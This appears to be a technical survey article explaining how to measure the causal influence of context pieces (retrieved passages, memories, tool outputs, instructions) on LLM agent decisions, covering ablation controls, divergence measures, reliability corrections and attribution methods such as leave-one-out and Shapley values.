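# Component Scores and Causal Influence: Measuring How Context Changes What AI Systems Decide

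## What component scores measure and what causal influence means

Large language models (LLMs) produce text by assigning probabilities to what might come next, given the text they receive. In most products, that text includes much more than the user's question. Software around the model adds the developer's standing instructions, documents from a search, results from other programs and notes from earlier conversations. The *context* is everything the model receives at the time of a decision, apart from its trained weights. The model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can answer from training alone.

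Developers mostly test such systems part by part. They check whether the search found the right document or the model called the right program, and each check yields a *component score*. The *causal influence* of a piece of context is instead the difference its absence would have made to the system's decision. A good component score does not guarantee any influence, because the search can find the right document and the model can still ignore it, misread it or not need it.

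### One request and the four kinds of context

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent (a model that works in several steps and can act through other programs) to decide refund requests. A customer writes that their headphones have stopped working and asks for a refund.

Before the message arrives, the context holds a *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions, which here are to check the order record and then approve or refuse each request. The software then searches a memory store, a database of notes from past conversations, and adds one *memory*, a note that the customer once said this shop always refunds electronics. Next, a retriever, a search program that ranks passages by similarity to the query, adds five *retrieved documents* from the shop's policy pages. The top one reads: "We refund goods that fail within 60 days of delivery, unless the customer damaged them."

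After reading all this, the model doesn't decide yet. It writes a tool call, which is a structured request to another program, in this case for the order record. The program runs, and its *tool output* (arrival date, price, any repair notes) is added to the context. The model then runs again on the longer text and approves or refuses.

Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, write the same idea as a formula. An assembly function combines separate components into the context $C$, and the model's output $Y$ follows the distribution $P(Y \mid C)$. The components include instructions, external knowledge, memory, the user's query, the definitions of the available tools, and the current state of the user or the world. Deployed agents can draw on more sources. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*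 (2026) describes a coding agent whose context also includes project files and "skills", which are guides that the agent loads when it needs them.

An agent's context keeps changing during a task. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) describes a repeated cycle in which the system assembles, modifies and compresses the context as the agent calls tools and accumulates state. This matters for measurement because an early piece of context can affect a decision in two ways. The policy passage may influence the refund decision directly, and it may also lead the model to look up the arrival date, which then influences the decision.

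### The usual score for each part

Retrieval scores start from *relevance*: how closely a document matches the query, as judged by a person, a model or a similarity score. Suppose the shop has two relevant passages and the retriever places them at ranks 1 and 3 of its five results. *Recall at k* is the share of all relevant documents that appear among the first $k$ results, so recall at 5 is 2/2, or 1. *Precision at k* is the share of those $k$ results that are relevant, here 2/5, or 0.4. Neither depends on the order within the five. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) does:

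$$\text{DCG}_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG}_k = \frac{\text{DCG}_k}{\text{IDCG}_k}$$

Here $rel_i$ is the relevance grade of the document at rank $i$, and $\text{IDCG}_k$ is the value for the best possible ordering. With grades of 1 and 0, the shop's list scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The ideal order, with the relevant passages at ranks 1 and 2, would score about 1.63, so nDCG is about 0.92.

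The logarithm in the formula models a person who reads from the top and gradually loses interest. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, object that an LLM takes in the whole list at once. They also object to scoring every irrelevant passage as zero, because a *distractor*, a passage that resembles the query but does not contain the answer, can lead a model to a wrong answer, whereas a person would skim past it.

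*Tool-call accuracy* compares the model's calls with a reference list. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as correct only if every required call is present with the right arguments. On its sample of 309 tasks, 14 models scored between 66.7% and 86.4% with the standard call format. The tasks came from a public benchmark, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, which introduced a way of checking calls by their syntax tree, the parsed structure of the code, so that the check scales to thousands of functions. *UniToolCall* (2026) reports both a strict score, in which one flawed call reduces the whole task to zero, and a flexible score, which gives credit for the share of correct calls. An agent with three good calls out of four gets 0 under the strict rule and 0.75 under the flexible one. Tool-call accuracy does not measure what the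 model later does with the returned data.

For memory, the usual measure is a *hit rate*. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) defines Hit@k as the share of questions for which the top $k$ retrieved entries include at least one piece of the labelled evidence:

$$\text{Hit@}k = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\left[R_k(q) \cap E_q \neq \varnothing\right]$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $R_k(q)$ is the evidence retrieved for question $q$, and $E_q$ is the evidence that the question needs. This measure is lenient. If a customer gave one address in March and a new one in June, retrieving only the March note can count as a hit. *EvoMemState* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead examined complete retrieval, on questions whose answers depend on several linked memories. Three of the five memory systems it examined missed some of the relevant information in 58% to 62% of cases.

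*Instruction compliance* is the share of applicable instructions in the system prompt that the agent follows. A person or a model can judge it from the answer, or a program can check it in the logs. *Beyond Task Completion* (2025) used a program to check the logs for whether the agent looked up the relevant policies as it worked. In one scenario, an agent made all its tool calls in the correct order but scored only 33% on policy adherence because it acted without consulting the safety guidelines.

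Finally, *groundedness* measures whether the supplied context supports the statements in an answer, regardless of what produced them. In *MuninAI* (2026), a judge model checks each claim in an answer against the documents retrieved in the same run and reports the fraction that they support. The score is undefined for models without retrieval, yet such models still answered between 34% and 41% of the questions correctly in that experiment. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, separately counts correct answers that the supplied memories do not support.

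### Causal influence

Let $C$ be the full context, $s$ one piece of it, and $C \setminus s$ the same context with that piece removed. The causal influence of $s$ is the difference between the output distributions $P(Y \mid C)$ and $P(Y \mid C \setminus s)$, with everything else equal. For a particular decision $d$, such as "approve", it comes down to one number:

$$\Delta_s(d) = P(d \mid C) - P(d \mid C \setminus s)$$

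The decision $d$ covers every reply that amounts to an approval, however the model words it. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) provides a formal basis for grouping replies this way. It defines a prompt's causal effect on events in the output, which are sets of possible texts, rather than on single words or word fragments. Without this grouping, a passage that only changed "Certainly" to "Of course" would count as having an effect.

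Measuring probabilities also reveals shifts that don't change the final answer. If a passage raises the probability of "approve" from 0.05 to 0.45, the most likely decision is still "refuse", even though the passage had a large effect. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score for such cases. The score is the distance between the model's answer distribution and a chosen target answer without the context, minus the same distance with the context. In the simplest version, the distance is the probability the model assigns to answers other than the target, so the score equals $\Delta_s(d)$. The score is positive when the context moves the model towards the target and negative when it moves the model away.

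*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) gives a coarser, yes-or-no definition. A piece of information is influential if the model gives the answer it points to, and rarely gives that answer without it. The answer doesn't have to be correct. Because this definition compares only outputs, it excludes a document that merely reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway, even if the model drew on the document internally.

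Asking a model what influenced it is unreliable. Zhou and colleagues tested whether eleven leading models reported being influenced by a user's suggestion when, and only when, it had changed their answer. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where random guessing scores 0.50. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) looks for single words whose removal changes a model's output even though the model predicts it won't. Researchers therefore estimate influence by running the model with and without a piece of the context and comparing the outputs.

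"Everything else equal" is ambiguous for agents because removing context can change what they do next. If the shop removes the policy passage, for example, the agent may never look up the order. The experimenter can let that happen and measure the passage's total effect on the decision, or supply the same order record anyway and measure only the direct effect. Both measurements are legitimate, but the two effects can differ in size.

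### The same document in three cases

Suppose three customers send the shop the same message about broken headphones. The retriever returns the 60-day policy passage with a relevance score of 0.90 each time, since the query and the passage don't change. Only the order records differ. One pair arrived 35 days ago and failed, so the shop should approve the refund. Another pair also arrived 35 days ago, but a repair note reports water inside, so the shop should refuse. The last pair arrived this morning and never worked. Almost any shop would refund it, so the model's parametric knowledge is enough to decide the case.

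| Case | Correct decision | P(approve) without the passage | P(approve) with the passage | Influence on "approve" | Change in P(correct decision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed after 35 days | Approve | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Water damage | Refuse | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Dead on arrival | Approve | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent always picks the likelier option, the passage changes its decision from refusal to approval for the first two customers, but doesn't change its decision for the customer with the dead headphones.

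The passage's *utility*, given in the last column, is how much it improves the result for a given model in a given situation. Utility can be negative. For the water-damaged pair, the passage lowers the chance of a correct decision from 0.60 to 0.30. Averaged over the three customers, the passage raises the probability of approval by 0.20 but doesn't change accuracy, even though a developer who looked only at retrieval would count all three cases as successes.

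A better relevance score would not fix this. A relevance score compares the passage with the query, but the customers differ in their order records. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) reports a similar limit in experiments on memory in group decisions by LLMs. In one condition, choosing facts by relevance failed even when the experimenters knew the exact relevance of every fact, because a fact's usefulness depended on the balance of evidence between the competing options.

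*Was the context a proper reason for the decision?* The policy passage is a proper thing to consult, though the model misapplied it in the water-damage case, since the exception is in the same sentence as the rule. The memory is different. If the note about the shop always refunding electronics, rather than the policy, had raised "approve" from 0.40 to 0.70 for the customer whose headphones simply failed, its influence and utility would be the same as the passage's, and the decision would be correct. But the decision would rest on the customer's own belief about the shop, and the same note would raise "approve" just as much for a refund that the policy forbids.

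*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for failures of this kind, in which a memory is related to the request and correctly retrieved but should not settle the answer. In one example, a user's preference for concise writing does not justify leaving required details out of a team report. Comparing probabilities cannot show whether a reason is proper. Judging that requires a standard from outside the model, such as the shop's policy, the law or the terms of the task.

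Groundedness does not measure causal influence. Suppose the agent tells the customer with the dead headphones that the shop refunds goods that fail within 60 days. The retrieved passage fully supports the statement, so groundedness is perfect, even though the passage had no influence on the approval. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) separate these two properties for citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A model can answer from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a retrieved page that agrees. The citation is correct, but the answer did not come from that page. They call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it, and they found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment did not meet this standard. A correct but unfaithful citation still has some value, because a reader can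 check the claim against the cited page.

### What component scores are good for

The best argument for component scores is that they take little compute, are repeatable, and help to locate faults. Once people have labelled the relevant documents, a developer can compare twenty retrievers without running the LLM. Trappolini and colleagues point out that judging the final answers requires generating a new response for every context, even when two contexts contain the same passages in a different order. A deterministic scorer like the one Patel and colleagues used also gives the same set of calls the same score every time.

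Component scores may help most with locating faults. *Conversational No-code, Multi-agentic Disease Module Identification and Drug Repurposing Prediction with ChatDRex* (2025), which presents a biomedical assistant, scores the agent's tool calls separately from its account of the results, so choosing the wrong tool and misreading the right tool's output show up as different errors. In the refund shop, a wrong decision might come from a mistyped order number. Tool-call accuracy would expose that mistake, while an influence measurement would show only that the order record pushed the model towards the wrong answer. *DyadMem* goes further and scores each stage of a memory system on error-free inputs, so a mistake in storing a note does not lower the score for finding it. It also compares answers from perfect memories with answers from the full system, but warns that the gap between them is not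 a causal breakdown of the errors at each stage.

A component score does not measure influence, but it might predict influence well enough to stand in for it. Two findings give reason to doubt this. Trappolini and colleagues found contexts with equal retrieval scores whose answer accuracy differed by up to nine points. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) found that an agent acted on a correctly retrieved, up-to-date fact in only 30 of 55 episodes. These results do not rule out settings where such easily obtained scores also predict effects on decisions, and it remains an open question which settings those are.

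## Measuring influence by removing or changing context

To find out whether a component score predicts influence, researchers need a measurement of influence to compare it with. The basic method is *context ablation*, in which they remove a piece of context, run the model again and see what changes. Many experiments alter the piece instead of removing it, but otherwise follow the same steps.

### The steps of an ablation

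The experimenter first chooses a unit of context to remove or change, such as a sentence, a document, a memory, a tool result or a line of the system prompt. This choice affects the result. In the refund shop, the policy sentence contains both the 60-day rule and the exception for damage. The rule pushes the model towards approval and the exception pushes it towards refusal, so deleting the whole sentence measures only their net effect. Deleting the exception alone might show that it has a large influence, even if the net effect is small.

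The experimenter then chooses a change.

| Change | In the refund shop | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Take out the policy passage | Whether the decision depends on the passage being there |
| Replace | Put a passage about delivery times in its place | Whether the decision depends on this content or just on some text being there |
| Contradict | Change "60 days" to "20 days" | Whether the decision follows the content of the passage |
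| Reword | State the same policy in other words | How far the decision moves when the meaning stays the same |
| Relabel | Present the same words as a customer's note | Whether the stated source or role of the text matters |
| Duplicate | Include the passage twice | Whether repetition adds weight |

Contradictory context is especially useful when the model may be able to answer correctly without the context. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), one question is about the capital of France, and the model is given a document with the true answer, a false one such as Tokyo, or an irrelevant fact. An answer of "Tokyo" almost certainly came from the document, whereas a model that answers "Paris" after reading the true document may not have used it. All the versions contain the same number of *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model reads, so length cannot explain a difference between them.

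In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) compared the effects of removing, replacing and duplicating passages on questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. Removing or replacing a passage made the answers much less accurate. Adding a second copy often didn't change the answer, but it still affected how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Removing two supporting passages together did far more damage than removing either one alone.

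That last result points to a weakness of deleting one piece at a time. If two of the shop's retrieved passages state the 60-day rule, the model can still read it after either one is deleted, so each passage appears to have no influence even though together they settle the decision. The model's parametric knowledge can also supply the missing rule. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletion could identify which claims came from a supplied passage. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, deleting single passages scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, so this method doesn't reliably show where a model got its answer.

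### Rerunning from the same state

For a single answer, the experimenter reruns the same model with the same settings and changes only the chosen piece. For an agent, the experimenter also has to restore the state the agent was in when it read that piece. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) describes a way to do this in a game where AI players argue and vote. The experimenters saved the state of 30 games at the start of each day, then replayed the day with one player's speeches reworded. The original and altered replays shared every model output up to the first reworded speech. The experimenters also replayed each day without rewording, because the model could return different responses to the same prompt even at *temperature* 0, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness.

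Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how much the method of restoring a model's state can affect estimates of a token's influence. At points in a maths solution where the model was nearly undecided between two tokens, Matteson swapped one for the other, let the model finish several times and checked whether the swap helped, hurt or did not affect the final answer. Two identical runs disagreed on 9% to 23% of these verdicts. Disagreement rose by a further 14 to 28 percentage points when Matteson restored the state by the usual method, feeding the earlier text back in as a new prompt.

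Rounding caused the disagreement. The computer adds numbers in a different order depending on how it groups requests and processes the text, which slightly changes the totals. Software that fixes the order removed all the disagreement. The errors also roughly cancelled out across many cases, so an average influence over hundreds of documents is much more reliable than a measurement of one document in one run.

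### Why deletion also changes length and position

Deleting a passage shortens the prompt, which can affect accuracy by itself. An answer might therefore improve after a deletion because the passage was misleading, or because the prompt became shorter. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) placed the information for a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and filler between them. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and even when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler. The effect varied widely between models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o kept a perfect score on simple sums, while Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points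 on multiple-choice questions. These are older models, but the results are a reason to check for length effects in any ablation.

Deleting a passage also moves every later passage forward, and it can change the numbers that an answer uses to cite its sources. In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept each document's label fixed to avoid renumbering, and compared deletion with replacement by neutral text of the same length in the same place. They measured how quickly a document's influence shrank as the number of documents grew, and the two methods gave almost the same slope (−0.104 and −0.112). This suggests that shifting the later passages had little effect on the result in that experiment. A developer can run the same comparison on a sample of cases before relying on plain deletion.

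### Four outcome measures

The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the decision changes when the context changes. It is easy to understand and requires only the final answers, but it misses changes in probability that leave the decision the same. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. The flip rate doesn't count this change because "yes" is still the most likely answer, even though the probability of "no" has tripled from 0.05 to 0.15.

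*Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD) does register it, because it compares the whole probability distributions. Let $P$ be the distribution over answers with the original context, $Q$ the distribution with the changed context, and $M$ the average of the two. Then

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

where $k$ runs over the possible answers. JSD is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. For the fall from 0.95 to 0.85, it is about 0.02.

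JSD is never negative, so it can't show whether a passage pushed the model towards approval or refusal. For that, the experimenter needs a *signed effect*, such as the average of $\Delta_s(d)$, the change in the probability of one chosen decision. The *change in accuracy* shows whether the context made decisions better or worse, but it requires known correct answers. The three customers from the refund shop show how far these measures can diverge:

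| Measure | Effect of the policy passage |
|---|---|
| Flip rate | 2 of 3 decisions change |
| Average JSD | 0.04 |
| Average signed effect on "approve" | +0.20 |
| Change in accuracy | 0 |

Since one decision improves and another gets worse, a developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the passage did nothing.

Calculating JSD also requires the model's answer probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The experimenter can estimate them by running each version many times and counting the answers. Long written answers have no short list of options to count, so Liu and colleagues hold the original answer fixed and calculate how much less probable each of its tokens becomes when a document is missing. This takes much less computation than generating new text because the model only has to score an existing answer.

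### "Compared to What?"

Models change their answers in response to edits that shouldn't matter, which is a problem for all four measures. Yang and colleagues tested how much of a measured effect this can explain. They swapped every gendered word in 919 medical exam cases from a collection called MedQA, after excluding cases where the patient's gender was clinically relevant. An 8-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1 changed its diagnosis in 14.9% of the cases. When the researchers instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed its diagnosis in 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, although the 14.9% alone would have looked like serious gender bias.

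Their explanation comes from causal inference. A gender swap is a *compound treatment*, an intervention that bundles the factor of interest with other changes. Replacing "he" with "she" changes both the patient's gender and the wording, and the model may react to either. No edit can isolate gender, because the model receives it only as text. But an experimenter can measure how strongly the model reacts to a paraphrase, an edit of similar size that keeps the meaning. The paraphrase is a *baseline perturbation*, a change that should not affect the outputs, used to measure how much they move anyway.

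Their matched-paraphrase test works as follows. For each case $i$, the researchers make the targeted edit and count the share of tokens it changes. They ask another model to paraphrase the original text and change about the same share, with up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point. They run the tested model on the original $p_i$, the edited version $p_i'$ and the paraphrase $p_i''$, and calculate

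$$D_i = \text{JSD}(p_i, p_i') - \text{JSD}(p_i, p_i'')$$

where each JSD compares the model's answers to the two prompts. If the average $D_i$ is clearly above zero, the targeted edit moves the model more than rewording does. For the flip rate, which gives one number for the whole dataset, they repeatedly resample the cases and check how often the targeted edit comes out ahead.

A baseline paraphrase needs to change about as much of the text as the edit it is compared with. On one medical question, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, while paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. Comparing a heavy edit with a light paraphrase would therefore make the edit look more influential than it is.

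The researchers then reanalysed MedPerturb, a study which had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They used 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions about care and two Llama models. They tested four edits: swapping gender, removing gender, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding expressive language such as exclamations. With five outcome measures, this made 120 tests, of which 5 were significant after correction for multiple testing. All five were for expressive language on the smaller model. Because several measures covered the same answers, they amount to two positive results out of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. None of the gender edits had an effect significantly different from that of paraphrasing.

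Could the test simply be too strict to find anything? To check, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, and the test easily detected this. It also detected a much subtler effect in occupation classification. Given a biography, a model had to choose between "professor" and "nurse". Swapping the biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "nurse") by about 0.5. Very few answers changed, because the models were usually far more certain than that: for the larger model, the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points above the paraphrase baseline. The bias became clear when the researchers estimated a signed effect with the regression

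$$y_i' - y_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $y_i$ and $y_i'$ are the log-odds before and after the swap, $d_i$ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining variation. An effect that always pushes the same way adds up over thousands of biographies, while random movements mostly cancel.

The study doesn't rule out an effect of gender on medical answers. On the MedQA cases, a larger 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, a significant difference. The medical reanalysis had only 100 patient descriptions, so it could easily miss small effects. Paraphrases may also change the meaning slightly, which raises the baseline and makes a real effect harder to find. The effect of expressive language, however, may look somewhat larger than it was, because the paraphrasing model often changed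 too little text to match the heaviest edits.

A further reanalysis, which tested 14 demographic changes in 70 decisions about people, is harder to interpret. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger model's log-odds of a favourable "yes" by 1.00 on average, but none of the 14 changes passed the matched-paraphrase test. The test compared how much the answers moved and ignored the direction. If paraphrases pushed half the decisions up and half down, they could move the answers as much as the demographic change did, yet have an average effect close to zero. A consistent shift of 1.00 could then still be a real bias. Settling the question would require a signed comparison with the paraphrases.

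### Controls for context ablation

The same reasoning applies when an experimenter deletes a document. Comparing the answers with and without it mixes the effect of its content with random variation and the effect of a shorter prompt. To separate these, the experimenter reruns the unmodified input to see how often the decision changes by itself, and deletes an irrelevant passage of equal length to see how much any deletion of that size matters. The document's influence is the part of the change that exceeds what these two controls produce.

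Comparing an edit only with reruns of the same prompt is not enough to establish its influence. In the medical reanalysis, Yang and colleagues compared each edit with both reruns and paraphrases. Of the 24 combinations, 14 showed more change than the reruns, but 12 of those 14 showed no clear difference from the paraphrases. The two comparisons used somewhat different statistics, so these counts give only a rough estimate of how many false findings would result from using reruns alone.

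Vohra, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?*, used both controls on questions that require a table and a linked Wikipedia passage. They ran each case three times with the full context and three times without the passage that contained the answer. In most cases they also did three runs that kept the answer passage but removed another of similar length. Removing the answer passage lowered accuracy by 77.6 percentage points. Removing the other passage caused no measurable drop, so neither random variation nor the shorter prompt can explain the result.

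The controls show that the passage's content caused the drop in these 64 cases, but the size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary use. The researchers deliberately chose cases in which earlier runs had been right with the passage and wrong without it. In a much broader comparison, answers were 29 to 31 points more accurate when the passage was present, though those contexts also differed in other ways.

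The controls change the estimate more in less extreme cases. Du (2026), in *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, studied questions that a small model had answered wrongly from retrieved documents. Deleting passages that didn't support the correct answer fixed 13.6% of the failures, and adding missing evidence fixed 32.8% of the failures where some was missing. But deletion also shortened the prompt by about 451 tokens on average, so Du used a separate sample to compare the edits with irrelevant text of matched length and position. This left effects of 10.1 percentage points for deletion and 22.3 points for added evidence. Because the samples differ, the difference between the two sets of figures isn't the exact effect of length, but most of the effect seems to come from the content.

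Irrelevant text can affect a model's answers, which complicates its use as a control. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model tried to solve problems after reading a long prompt with several proposed solutions. As a control, the experimenters replaced these with solutions to unrelated problems. Of the model's 192 wrong answers in this control, 104 matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. A control passage in the refund shop should therefore not contain a different deadline or a decision about another customer. Using several control passages would also help, because experimenters could then see whether the result depends on which passage they use.

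### Why a near-zero correlation can mislead

A developer who has measured the influence of many documents can then correlate it with their retrieval scores. A correlation near zero suggests that the scores don't predict influence, but noisy measurements or a sample with too narrow a range of documents can produce the same result even when the scores predict influence quite well.

Noise weakens a correlation by a known amount. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between items, as opposed to random error. It runs from 0 to 1. If the errors are independent, then

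$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\text{rel}_{\text{score}} \times \text{rel}_{\text{influence}}}$$

Suppose the true correlation between retrieval score and influence is 0.6. The retrieval score has no measurement error, so its reliability is 1, but the influence measure has a reliability of 0.25. The observed correlation will be about $0.6 \times \sqrt{1 \times 0.25} = 0.3$.

Reliability can easily be this low. For example, the true influence of documents might vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the decisions might be close, with probabilities around 0.5. If the experimenter estimates each influence from $n$ runs with the document and $n$ without it, the random error has a variance of about $0.5/n$, while the true influence has a variance of $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

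| Runs with and without each document | Reliability of measured influence | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

Because reruns are expensive, it is common to do only one run of each kind, which makes a fairly strong relationship look very weak. Adding more documents makes the estimate more precise, but it still converges to 0.16 instead of 0.6.

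Reliability also limits how strongly any score can correlate with another measure. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that a measure with a reliability of 0.40 cannot show a correlation above $\sqrt{0.40}$, or about 0.63, even with a perfect criterion. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a more extreme case from a comparison of AI judges with human workers. The study repeatedly split the human raters into two halves and compared the halves' average ratings for each occupation. The halves barely agreed, and the estimated reliability of the full set was 0.093. Under the usual assumptions, even a score that matched the true values perfectly would correlate with those ratings at only about 0.30.

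An experimenter can estimate the reliability of an influence measure in the same way, by splitting the reruns into two halves and correlating the results. Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{\text{rel}_{\text{score}} \times \text{rel}_{\text{influence}}}$ to estimate the true one works badly when reliability is low, because a small error in a divisor close to zero changes the result greatly. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) caps corrected correlations at 1 and −1 because the division can produce impossible values outside that range. *Measured or Real?* (2026) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the expected squared error of the simple correction is infinite. The correction helps once reliability is well estimated. In a simulation with 500 items, it cut the squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. When the data are very noisy, it is therefore better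 to do more reruns than to apply the formula.

*Restricted range* is a separate problem. A retriever may score thousands of documents between 0 and 1, but the model reads only the best few, which might all score between 0.85 and 0.95. Deleting documents from the context can measure influence only for those few. Relevance scores might separate useful documents from useless ones very well across the whole collection, yet hardly vary among the documents tested.

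If influence rises steadily with the score and the scatter around that trend is constant, the reduced correlation is

$$r_{\text{restricted}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation across all documents and $u$ is the standard deviation of the scores among the tested documents, divided by their standard deviation among all documents. If $r$ is 0.6 and the scores vary only 30% as much as in the full collection, the correlation falls to 0.22. If noise has already reduced 0.6 to 0.3, it falls to 0.09. In a sample of 100 documents, an experimenter could not reliably tell that from zero.

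*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.026 between a document's usefulness when read alone and its measured influence on an agent's search. Both problems may affect this result, because the study could test only documents that had already reached the agent's top ten. The true correlation could still be low, and neither problem could turn a strong positive relationship into a clearly negative one.

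The right range depends on what the developer is deciding. A developer who wants to reorder the ten documents the model already reads needs the correlation among those ten, and a low value there is a real warning. Finding out whether the retriever is better than a random choice also requires testing documents from further down the list, by adding some to the context and measuring their effect.

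## Attributing an answer to parts of the context

In an ablation, an experimenter picks one piece of context and measures its effect. A developer often starts from the output instead. If the shop's agent refuses a refund with forty sentences in its context, the developer wants to know which of them produced the refusal. *Attribution* assigns each part of the context a share of responsibility for an output. The parts, which researchers call *sources*, can be documents, sentences or single words.

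*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gave the task its current form. It distinguishes *contributive* attribution, which looks for the sources that caused a statement, from *corroborative* attribution, which looks for sources that support it. Suppose the agent misreads the exception for damaged goods and refuses a valid claim. A contributive method should point to the exception, while a corroborative method may find nothing because no page supports the refusal.

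### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

*Leave-one-out* is the simplest contributive method. The developer keeps the response $R$ that the model gave to the query $Q$, removes each source $s_i$ in turn, and calculates how much less probable the same response becomes:

$$\text{LOO}_i = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus s_i, Q)$$

Since $R$ already exists, the model doesn't need to generate new text. Each calculation takes one *forward pass*, a single run of the text through the model, so a context with $n$ sources needs $n + 1$ passes.

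Like any method that deletes one piece at a time, this one gives misleading scores when sources overlap or matter only in combination. Suppose the probability of "approve" is 0.1 without any documents and 0.9 with document A, document B or both, because both state the same policy. When both are present, removing either one changes nothing, so each scores 0 (using plain probabilities instead of logarithms for simplicity). Now suppose A contains the 60-day rule, B contains the delivery date, and the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 only when both are present. Removing either one loses the whole gain, so each scores 0.8, and the scores add up to twice the actual rise.

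The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, instead averages what a source adds over every order in which the sources could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the probability of the answer when the context holds only the sources in $S$, $\pi$ runs over the possible orders of the sources, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of sources that come before $i$ in order $\pi$. When either document is enough, A adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of 0.4. When both are needed, A adds 0.8 only if it comes second, so its average is again 0.4.

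| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Both are needed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.8 |

Shapley values always add up to the total gain, here 0.8. This makes them attractive for dividing money, and *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses them to divide revenue among documents. But a developer who wants to shorten the context learns little from a value of 0.4, since deleting one document removes none of the gain in the top row and all of it in the bottom row. Leave-one-out correctly predicts the effect of a single deletion, but a developer who sees two zeros might delete both copies of the policy and lose the whole gain.

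The last column gives the *interaction* between the documents, $v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$, which is negative when they can replace each other and positive when they depend on each other. Neither score shows the interaction by itself, but with two documents it equals twice the difference between the leave-one-out score and the Shapley value, so a developer who has both scores can calculate it. With more documents, there are too many possible interactions for two scores per document to capture.

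Exact Shapley values also require a result for every subset of the sources, which means 32 subsets for five documents and more than a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids this problem by splitting the answer into key points and scoring how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is then a weighted sum of the best support for each point, and the exact Shapley values can be calculated from the scores by arithmetic. This takes little compute, but it assigns credit for support, so a source can receive a large share even if the model would have written the same answer without it.

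### ContextCite: learning from random ablations

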